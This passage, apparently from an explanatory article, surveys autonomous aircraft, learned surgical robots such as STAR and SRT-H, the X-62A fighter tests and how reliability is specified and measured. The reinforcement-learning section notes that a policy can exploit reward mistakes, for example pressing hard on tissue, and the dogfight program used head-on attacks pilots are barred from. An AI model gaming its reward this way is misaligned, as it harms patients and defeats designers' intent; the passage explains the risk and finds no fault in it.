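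AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA said it was investigating. Despite the headline, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, was still collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to a statement reposted on aviazionecivile.it, an Italian aviation forum. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

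### Cargo aircraft without a pilot on board

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that often carries cargo. It is meant to handle taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing on every flight. Because the system is for everyday use, it has to meet the normal safety requirements. Garmin could argue for a lower standard for Autoland because that system is for emergencies.

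In October 2026, one of Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravans taxied, took off and landed automatically at Albuquerque, New Mexico. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) reports that a safety pilot was on board and a second pilot supervised from California, more than 700 miles away. The FAA's announcement did not mention a safety pilot, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*. The flight was part of a three-year federal programme that collects data for future certification standards (Daleo, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, 2026). The company plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

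The aircraft would still have a pilot in command, but on the ground. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics told The Air Current that this person would be responsible and accountable for the flight. The pilot would depend entirely on the information the system sends down, and if the radio link failed, the aircraft would have to continue without supervision.

A remote pilot also can't look out of the window for other aircraft. Reliable Robotics uses radar and a collision-avoidance program called ACAS X to detect traffic and advise the pilot how to avoid it. In April 2026, the company announced that it had finished a series of test flights around airports for the FAA, which was still finalising its standards for this equipment.

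Reliable Robotics said in March 2026 that the FAA had accepted its certification plans. This settles how the company will try to show that its system is safe, but the company still has to produce the evidence. Nexithon Technologies expects the first approval in 18 to 24 months, which would mean 2028, and that approval would still require a pilot on board. Reliable Robotics' chief executive expects flights without a pilot to be at least three years away.

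Merlin, based in Boston, is seeking its first civil approval in New Zealand. In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and the program that handles radio communication had passed the third stage of the regulator's software review, which checks that the software has been tested against its requirements. The company and the regulator have also agreed on the evidence Merlin must provide for the learned software that interprets speech.

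Later that month, New Zealand allowed Merlin to approve certain design changes itself, according to Ryan (2026) in *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority*. This authority applies to Merlin as a design organisation and does not certify its autopilot or any aircraft. Merlin also wants to adapt the autopilot for large freighters. According to AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft*, the company would first have to show how the system copes with failures and unusual conditions, and the system is expected to assist pilots before it replaces any.

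Test flights are further ahead than certification. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that a Caravan converted by another company, Joby, had flown 3,199 miles across the US without its safety pilot touching the controls. The safety pilot was aboard in case of an emergency, but none occurred. A company that wants to remove that pilot has to show that its system can handle emergencies.

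## Surgery and flight by systems that learned from data

Most of the machines described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. Claude was an exception, but it only drafted two of Perseverance's drives and never controlled the rover's wheels. Researchers have also trained software that directly moves surgical instruments or flies a fighter aircraft. Autonomous surgical robots are still largely confined to academic research, partly because of ethical and regulatory concerns, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

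### Learning by copying and learning by trial

In **imitation learning**, people perform a task many times while a computer records the camera pictures and the robot's movements. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then learns to produce a similar movement for each picture. If the network outputs *f*(*o*) for picture *o* and the person made movement *a*, training might minimise the average of |*f*(*o*) − *a*|² over all the recordings. Engineers call the trained network a **policy** because it determines what the robot does in each situation.

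A robot trained to imitate demonstrations never copies them exactly, and a small error can take it to a position that nobody demonstrated, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going astray at each step and can never recover. On average, it will spend about 5 steps of a 100-step task astray, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task. If it could recover after a single step, the averages would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

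**Reinforcement learning** works by trial and error. Designers write a reward, a score for each step, and the training procedure changes the policy to raise the expected total. That total is usually *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ and so on, where *γ* is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training usually takes place in a simulator because the early attempts are so bad. A policy trained this way can find methods that no person has shown it, but it can also exploit mistakes in the reward. If designers reward a robot for reaching a needle quickly and forget to penalise pressure on tissue, it may learn to press hard.

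Nobody could write a rule for every shape of gallbladder, but a network trained on many of them can often handle a new one because it responds to similarities that nobody had to describe. Engineers don't choose which similarities it uses, so they can't list all the conditions in which it will fail. A policy trained on a phantom, an artificial model of an organ, may work well on the phantom but fail when the background or the look of the tissue changes, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SurgVIL*. Rule-based software also has blind spots, but its designers can often name them. For example, the rover team knew that AutoNav could not recognise sand, so they marked sandy ground for it.

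### A robot that planned its stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) used a neural network for only part of its work. Saeidi and colleagues reported in 2022 that the robot had joined two ends of intestine through keyhole incisions in live pigs. This is difficult for surgeons because the tissue is soft and moves, and a badly placed stitch can let the join leak.

STAR's network located the points where the line of stitches should start and end, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. Conventional software planned the stitches. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a person had to approve the plan before the robot carried it out by itself. STAR also relied on a camera system that tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue and measured the tissue's surface in three dimensions.

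In four pigs, STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. It placed 66.28 per cent of them correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. About one stitch in three needed some correction, so the robot was not yet ready to work unattended.

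If a stitch went in the wrong place, engineers could check the markers, the measured surface, the plan and the arm's movement separately. **End-to-end learning** removes most of these intermediate results. The network turns pictures directly into movements, without producing a drawing of the stitches for a surgeon to approve.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) learned to turn images into movements through an intermediate step that people can read. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical built it around a research version of the da Vinci robot. The system needs no markers on the tissue.

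*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot completed one phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had trained on. In this phase, the surgeon closes and cuts the duct that carries bile from the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it with blood. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts between the clips.

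The team divided the phase into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a standard position. The returns, almost half the tasks, were simple movements away from the tissue, though the robot still had to make them without tearing anything.

SRT-H uses two networks. Every three seconds, the high-level network examines the five latest pictures from the main camera and produces three outputs:

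- a task instruction, such as "clip third clip right tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"
- a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed.

The low-level network receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise. It combines the instruction with pictures from the main camera and two small cameras on the robot's wrists, then generates about two seconds of movement.

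Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show these corrections. In one, the clip applier is about to close around both tubes, and the high-level network redirects it to just one of them. In another, the grasper misses the gallbladder and tries again. SRT-H corrected itself an average of about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science.

These corrections matter because the tasks depend on one another. If a robot completed each of 17 tasks 97 per cent of the time and could not retry, it would finish the whole sequence in 60 per cent of attempts (0.97¹⁷). To finish the sequence in 95 per cent of attempts, it would need to succeed at each task 99.7 per cent of the time.

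The high-level network was less accurate. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the research, reports that it chose the right task 97 per cent of the time, the right flag 95 per cent and the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70 per cent. It could still succeed because it looked again three seconds later. This allowed it to recover from a missed grasp, but it could not undo a cut if the scissors had already closed on the wrong tissue.

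### Training on deliberate mistakes

The training set contained about 18,000 demonstrations, with roughly 20 hours of recordings. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries from 34 pig organs. For a recovery, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected its position. Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who leads the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict how the robot might fail and add those mistakes by hand. The robot could therefore learn to recover from errors the team had predicted, and perhaps from similar ones.

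A gallbladder can only be cut once, so the operators used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They used a working clip or made a real cut only on the last repetition. The team then altered the recordings of the scissors so the network would learn to close the scissors fully.

According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations used to train SRT-H, after a surgical resident had taught them. One of them made about 94 per cent of the demonstrations, so SRT-H learned mostly from one person's hand movements, not from the combined judgement of many surgeons. Krieger, however, described the method as watching expert surgeons.

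The team also left out about 10 per cent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. The training data therefore lack some of the cases in which a surgeon has to think hardest. The tasks refer to the "left tube", which is typically the bile duct, and the "right tube".

People had exposed both tubes before the recordings began. SRT-H learned where to clip and cut them, but it didn't have to work out whether they were the right structures. Identifying them correctly is critical in a patient because a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for the smaller duct from the gallbladder.

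### What SRT-H did not do

People loaded each clip and swapped the clip applier for scissors while the robot paused. They could also stop the robot, but never had to during the eight tests. Krieger described a similar future role for surgeons, who would watch and take over if necessary.

SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team ran it slowly to give people time to intervene. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. It measured only how they moved, so it can't show which would have been better for a patient.

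The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not trained on tissue that looked like this. Real bleeding is harder to handle because blood keeps covering the tubes and the surgeon has to stop the flow. According to ZME Science, the wrist cameras were too bulky to fit through keyhole ports, so this version of the robot could not have performed ordinary keyhole surgery on a patient. Eight successes are also too few to show that failures would be rare.

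On Science Friday, Krieger divided the operation into three parts and said the robot had done the middle one. The robot did not free the gallbladder from the liver or take it out of a body. ZME Science's headline nevertheless credits it with "a full operation" without human help, although the article says a person reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. New Atlas describes a complete gallbladder removal on "a realistic human-like model", but the organs came from pigs. Krieger may have added to the confusion by telling the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure".

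ZME Science also places SRT-H at level 4 on the scale of surgical autonomy, a higher level than Lee and colleagues found for any robot cleared by the FDA. This seems generous, because although the robot chose its next movement without human approval, people had chosen the treatment, prepared the anatomy and fixed the order of the tasks. A robot that carries out a task while someone watches fits level 2, even if the task is long and difficult.

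### Learning from surgical video

SRT-H's training required someone to operate a research robot for hours. Hospitals already have far more video of operations, but video doesn't record how the robot's joints moved. Two projects from August 2026 tried to use the video anyway.

Chen and colleagues estimated the movements from video. Their software adjusts a computer model of the instrument until its image matches each frame, then calculates how the instrument moved between frames. The estimated positions were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 for scissors. Errors this large would be dangerous in an operation, so the team gave the video half the weight of accurate recordings in training.

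They tested the policies on a da Vinci research robot with phantoms, pig organs and chicken breast covered in fake blood. Adding video substantially improved performance on real tissue for all three types of network. To check what caused the improvement, they trained other policies with extra phantom demonstrations or with the same videos but no movement estimates. The result for cutting gallbladder tubes is a limited test of learning from hospital video, because the clips for that task came from Hansen and colleagues' laboratory recordings of pig organs.

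In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used video to train a **world model**, a network that predicts what the camera will see next. They then trained the same network on demonstrations with recorded movements to predict movements too. The robot carries out the first few predicted movements, takes a new picture and predicts again. The initial video training raised the average success rate on four tasks from 63.5 to 77.8 per cent. All four tasks were in a simulator, so the results don't show how well the method would handle real tissue.

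A world model can also replace a real robot during testing. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) ran versions of SRT-H in generated video and compared the results with trials on real pig gallbladders. The success rates were almost identical over nine trials, three for each of three tasks, and the trials included a failure to place a clip. Testing in generated video could greatly reduce the number of organs needed. However, the video sometimes shows physically impossible events, and the judges had to decide whether each one represented a mistake by the policy.

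### When one part of a task fails

Other recent systems have had lower success rates than SRT-H on jobs that sound simpler. In *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025), a robot picked up a needle from a pig's stomach in 65 per cent of attempts. Its average success rate fell to 58.3 per cent when researchers added disturbances such as blood covering part of the view.

In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), the best policy reached the needle in every attempt and picked it up in 90 per cent of them. It passed the needle to the other gripper after two-thirds of those pickups, so its overall success rate was 60 per cent. A perfect handover would raise that rate to 90 per cent.

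A surgeon working alongside a robot can make up for some of its errors. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a learned assistant that held the thread while a surgeon stitched a phantom. The surgeon could easily work around errors of less than a centimetre. Two rounds failed because the robot was so far off that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it.

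Some researchers still prefer written rules. In *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation*, Huang, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) criticise policies learned by imitation as black boxes that give people little control over safety limits. Their system tracks the thread as a three-dimensional curve and uses written criteria to choose where to grip it. It can also keep the grippers out of a zone around a knot.

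Their system picked up the needle in 14 of 15 difficult trials, compared with 7 of 10 for an earlier method that measured the thread only once. With so few trials, the new method would do at least this much better by chance about one time in six, even if the two were equally good. The system also tightened a knot in 13 of 15 difficult trials.

The computer cannot accurately locate a piece of thread that runs parallel to the line between its two cameras. Every point along it looks much the same in both pictures, so the computer can't determine which points match. Engineers can plan around this weakness by moving the cameras or not gripping the thread there. A learned policy might handle such thread better, but finding out where it fails would take many more trials.

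### Learned surgery on live animals

A learned policy has cut tissue in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports tests of appendix removal on four rabbits in one day. To collect demonstrations in live tissue, a surgeon operated on a rabbit with handheld instruments that recorded their own movements, so the surgeon didn't need a robot.

During the tests, the policy updated its commands five times a second. It guided one instrument to grasp and lift the tissue, then another to cut it with an electric current. It completed its part in three rabbits, taking about 15 to 34 seconds in each. These times are too short to include opening and closing the abdomen, so "appendectomy" here refers to a brief part of the operation.

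In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position when the policy was due to take over, and a separate program that monitors the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act. The policy therefore succeeded every time it had control, but the whole robot succeeded in only three of four attempts, which is the figure that matters more to a patient. While the policy was in control, the pivot at the incision never moved more than 0.84 millimetres from its proper place, and the robot would have stopped at 5 millimetres.

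Software that learned from data can also help surgeons without touching tissue. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations on living subjects. Surgeons had a better view and reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. A mistake in controlling the camera usually results in a poor view, which the surgeon can notice and correct before cutting.

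Krieger said in July 2025 that his team's next step was to test SRT-H on live pigs. If those tests showed that the system was safe and effective, the team would design a first study in people and seek approval for it. He expected robots to take over simpler jobs first, such as suction or holding tissue.

### The X-62A fighter tests

Programs first learned to fly fighters in simulators. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, pitted a program from Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in five simulated dogfights. The program, which had trained by reinforcement learning, won all of them. The simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent, which a real pilot would have to judge by eye and instruments. It also made head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to use in training because of the risk of collision. Such attacks make sense for a program whose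 reward depends on winning and whose crashes do no damage.

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. It was suitable for testing learned programs because it already had safety limits that could disconnect an experimental controller and return the aircraft to its pilots. Learned programs first flew it in December 2022. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

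The programs began with simulated opponents. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres and later in attacks and head-on passes. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the program off, but did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft flew so close together that the pilots would have had very little time to recognise a bad manoeuvre and stop it. The tests therefore also depended on the X-62A's automatic limits and on rules about how close the two aircraft could fly.

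The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won. The flights are good evidence that a learned program can control a real fighter within set limits and with pilots ready to take over. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat, where an opponent would not follow the training rules.

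## How reliability is specified and measured

SRT-H clipped and cut eight gallbladders without help, one airline recorded 725 automatic landings with five failures, and Perseverance safely completed the two drives that Claude planned. Engineers must define what counts as a failure, and under what conditions, before they can judge how much any of these records proves.

**Reliability** is how rarely a machine fails to do its job under stated conditions. Safety means not causing harm. A rover that stopped at every pebble would be safe but unreliable. Perseverance had a milder form of this problem in 2024, when AutoNav kept stopping on rough ground. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its safety depends much more on reliability than a rover's does.

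A reliability figure applies only under the stated conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They add that engineers had no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The right measure of reliability also depends on how a system is used. A failure rate per hour suits a flight control computer, which works continuously. Garmin Autoland is used only in emergencies, so the useful figure is how often it fails when needed. For a Mars landing, the useful figure is the chance that the spacecraft survives the whole descent.

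A poorly chosen unit can make a machine seem more reliable than it is. Suppose an automatic landing system fails dangerously once in every 100 million landings. On two-hour flights, that is one failure per 200 million flight hours. On ten-hour flights, it is one per billion flight hours, even though the system is no better at landing.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

The worse a failure's effects would be, the rarer aviation regulators require it to be. The table gives the FAA's limits for airliners, from *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

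| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

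The limits are approximate. For the two worst classes, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times as high.

The billion-hour figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 types of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each type no more than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to use the same limit for electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

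Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a type of failure at this limit would have about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 types of failure were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average in that time. Most types therefore have to be much rarer than the limit. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

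The FAA does not normally allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. It also won't accept a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### Why testing cannot prove the target

If a machine fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*λt*). A test without failures shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *λ* if a machine with rate *λ* would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it. Setting e^(−*λt*) to 0.05 gives a test length of about 3/*λ* hours.

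For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 10,000 aircraft 34 years of flying day and night. If one failure occurred, they would need 54 years to reach the same level of confidence.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied this argument to a stricter target, one failure in 10 billion hours, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even if 10,000 copies of a system were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

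The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined whether programmers could take a shortcut by predicting a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as they repeatedly test it and fix each bug they find. In one experiment, the chance of failure for each input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was removed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

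Finding bugs gets slower as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

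In their other argument, an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. To be much more confident than that, the observer would need evidence besides the test.

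Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't shorten the testing, because engineers would have to test for just as long to show how rarely the programs fail together.

### What design evidence and service history can add

Regulators look for that other evidence in how engineers design and check the system. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it allows manufacturers to rely on what it calls **development assurance**. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part will not spread. These checks have to be more thorough when a failure could be more serious.

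These checks make errors less likely, but they don't measure the software's failure rate. The committee that wrote aviation's software standard examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors and concluded that they "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding an extremely low failure rate and then certifying software on evidence that could not show it met that rate.

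They also doubted that a developer's past success could prove much. If a method has produced *n* good systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will also be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance is about 92 per cent. This assumes the next project resembles the earlier ones, but engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar, say, an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system. A mathematical proof can rule out certain errors, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

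Simple designs make this evidence stronger. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can verify a system mathematically only if they design it with verification in mind, and that a reliability calculation is manageable only if few parts interact.

Service history also helps, and the FAA accepts it where the earlier aircraft and their use are comparable. But if a fleet has flown 100 million hours without a particular failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The evidence also comes after passengers have taken the risk, and a major change to the software makes some of it outdated.

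Good design and a long service record are more convincing together than either is alone. Suppose engineers could justify 99 per cent confidence that a program had no dangerous fault. If it has a fault that causes failures at a rate *λ*, its chance of running for *t* hours without failure is e^(−*λt*), so the expected failure rate after *t* failure-free hours is roughly 0.01 × *λ*e^(−*λt*). A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and one that causes very rare failures adds little to the expected rate. After 10 million failure-free hours, the expected rate is below 0.4 per billion hours whatever the value of *λ*, which is within aviation's limit.

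The 99 per cent is hard to justify. By the formula for past success, a method would need a record of 98 flawless programs out of 98. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the industry had missed the chance to collect such evidence, for example by counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

The same article describes two opposite reactions to their original argument. Some engineers wanted to stop using numerical rates for design errors because the numbers encourage self-deception. Others thought the regulators were right to certify software without proof of the billion-hour figure, since nobody could provide it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both views, arguing that engineers can't tell which set of practices is safer without some estimate of how often accidents will happen.

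They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Fast computers now make very long simulated tests feasible, though engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

The FAA says it has kept the Concorde-era figures because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. That safety record is good evidence for the whole method, which includes cautious design, maintenance and trained crews as well as calculations. It is weaker evidence for a new kind of software, such as a learned controller, because past success is mainly evidence about similar systems.

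### What eight operations can show

In surgery, reliability is most naturally measured per operation. SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its operations. If the chance of failure is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^8, which equals 0.05 when *p* is 31 per cent. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. There is even less evidence about the learned policy that removed rabbits' appendixes. The whole robot succeeded in three of four animals, which is compatible, at the same confidence, with a failure rate of up to 75 per cent.

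These figures assume that the trials resemble the cases the robot will face. The SRT-H study excluded about a tenth of its organs because of unusual anatomy. A robot that always succeeded on ordinary organs and always failed on unusual ones would fail in about a tenth of operations, and testing it only on ordinary organs would never reveal this.

A more useful standard is how often surgeons make the same mistake. In keyhole gallbladder removal, one of the most feared mistakes is damaging the main bile duct. Published estimates vary, but 3 injuries per 1,000 operations is typical. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a robot would need to complete 998 operations in a row without such an injury. If one injury occurred, it would need about 1,580 operations in all. Some surgical teams report a rate of 1 in 1,000, and showing that a robot's rate was no higher than that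 would take about 3,000 operations without an injury.

A hospital doing five of these operations a week would need almost four years to reach 998. That is slow but possible, unlike 3 billion hours of flying. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even a moderately dependable surgical robot might often reduce the risk, because human surgery was known to be quite failure-prone.

The comparison is fair only if the robot's cases are as difficult as the surgeons'. Even if the robot matched the surgeons' injury rate, it might still be worse at stopping bleeding or recognising when to call for help.

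### Judging a machine that exists only once

Statistics of this kind can't establish how reliable a whole rover is, because Perseverance has landed only once, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Garmin Autoland also has only one recorded use in a real emergency, which was successful, but Garmin could make test landings as well.

Engineers instead estimate the rover's reliability from that of its parts. They can measure how often a type of chip or motor fails by testing many copies, then calculate how those failures would affect the rover. Littlewood and Strigini write that this method has worked well for mechanical and electronic systems, but that it depends on a correct model of the design. If the engineers overlook a way for two parts to interact, the calculation will omit it.

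Design margins allow for some of what the reliability calculation misses. Perseverance has driven more than twice as far as its designers planned. Tests on the rover's full-size copy on Earth can expose design mistakes, but only under conditions that someone thought to try.

Some of the rover's tasks repeat often enough to estimate a failure rate. Its scheduling program has run about 400 plans without a fault that forced the team to return to the old method. If the plans were independent and equally difficult, the rate of such faults would be below about 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The real limit is less certain because the plans use the same software and hardware.

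### The airline accident record

Airlines have the best accident data of the three fields. Most countries have an agency, usually separate from the airlines and manufacturers, that investigates serious accidents and can often recover data from the flight recorders. The number of flights is well known, so analysts can calculate accident rates.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024. Seven of the accidents were fatal, or one for every 5.8 million of the year's 40.6 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident in nearly 12 million flight hours. For Concorde, the British regulators assumed one severe accident per million hours.

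The accident rate also depends on what counts as an accident. ICAO's rate for the same year was more than twice as high, at 2.56 per million departures, partly because ICAO also counts cases in which turbulence seriously injures someone but leaves the aircraft undamaged. Fatal accidents are so rare that their number can vary widely from year to year by chance.

These figures cover every cause, including weather, maintenance and pilots' mistakes. They show that airline flying is very safe with its present mix of people and machines, but they can't be used to judge how safe the automation would be without the crew, who deal with many of its failures before anyone is hurt.

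### Why surgical reports do not give a failure rate

In the US, medical device manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. No independent agency routinely investigates each case the way one would investigate an airliner crash.

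*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 adverse event reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Using estimates of the number of operations, the paper found about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, with little change from year to year.

That rate comes from older robots, and it could be too low because hospitals and manufacturers may not have reported every injury. It also includes some patients who would have died whatever instruments the surgeon had used, so it may overstate the harm caused by robots.

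For many newer devices, even the number of operations is missing. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports about medical devices that use AI. Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi can't act on its own because the surgeon holds the instruments, but if it shows the wrong position, it could lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

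TruDi's supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chose. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, before this change, including one about an injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

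The two stroke patients sued, alleging that TruDi's AI had contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. An accuracy figure also means little unless it is clear what the software had to get right and how large an error counted as a failure.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

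Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause, and the FDA gives the same warning about its database. Reports per year rose about ninefold after the change, but if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. Still, the increase is large enough to justify an investigation with access to the system's records and the number of operations, and neither the lawsuits nor the company's denial can replace one.

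Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them, or 8 per cent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The reports cover all kinds of problems with these devices, not only AI errors, and several may describe the same incident.

The count of device failures can change greatly after the reports are reviewed. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one, that no patient had been harmed, and that some of the other cases came from data display problems. The company did not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

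Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence because they follow a decision that a product needs correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. According to Reuters, that was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that problems with AI devices often appear soon after the devices reach hospitals, but a recall can concern a faulty cable or label as well as an algorithm.

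To calculate a real failure rate, hospitals would have to record every operation with a device, including the uneventful ones, and follow the patients afterwards. For a widely used robot such as the da Vinci, the records would accumulate quickly, because at the 2025 rate surgeons around the world complete 1,000 operations with it in less than three hours.

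## Component failures, redundancy and safe states

No single flight control computer is reliable enough to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers come closer to meeting it through **redundancy**, which means fitting several computers so that the others can carry on when one breaks.

Suppose an airliner has three computers, or channels, and needs at least two of them to work. Each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that a particular pair fails in the same hour is 1 in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). There are three possible pairs, so the aircraft loses two channels in the same hour about 3 times in 100 million hours.

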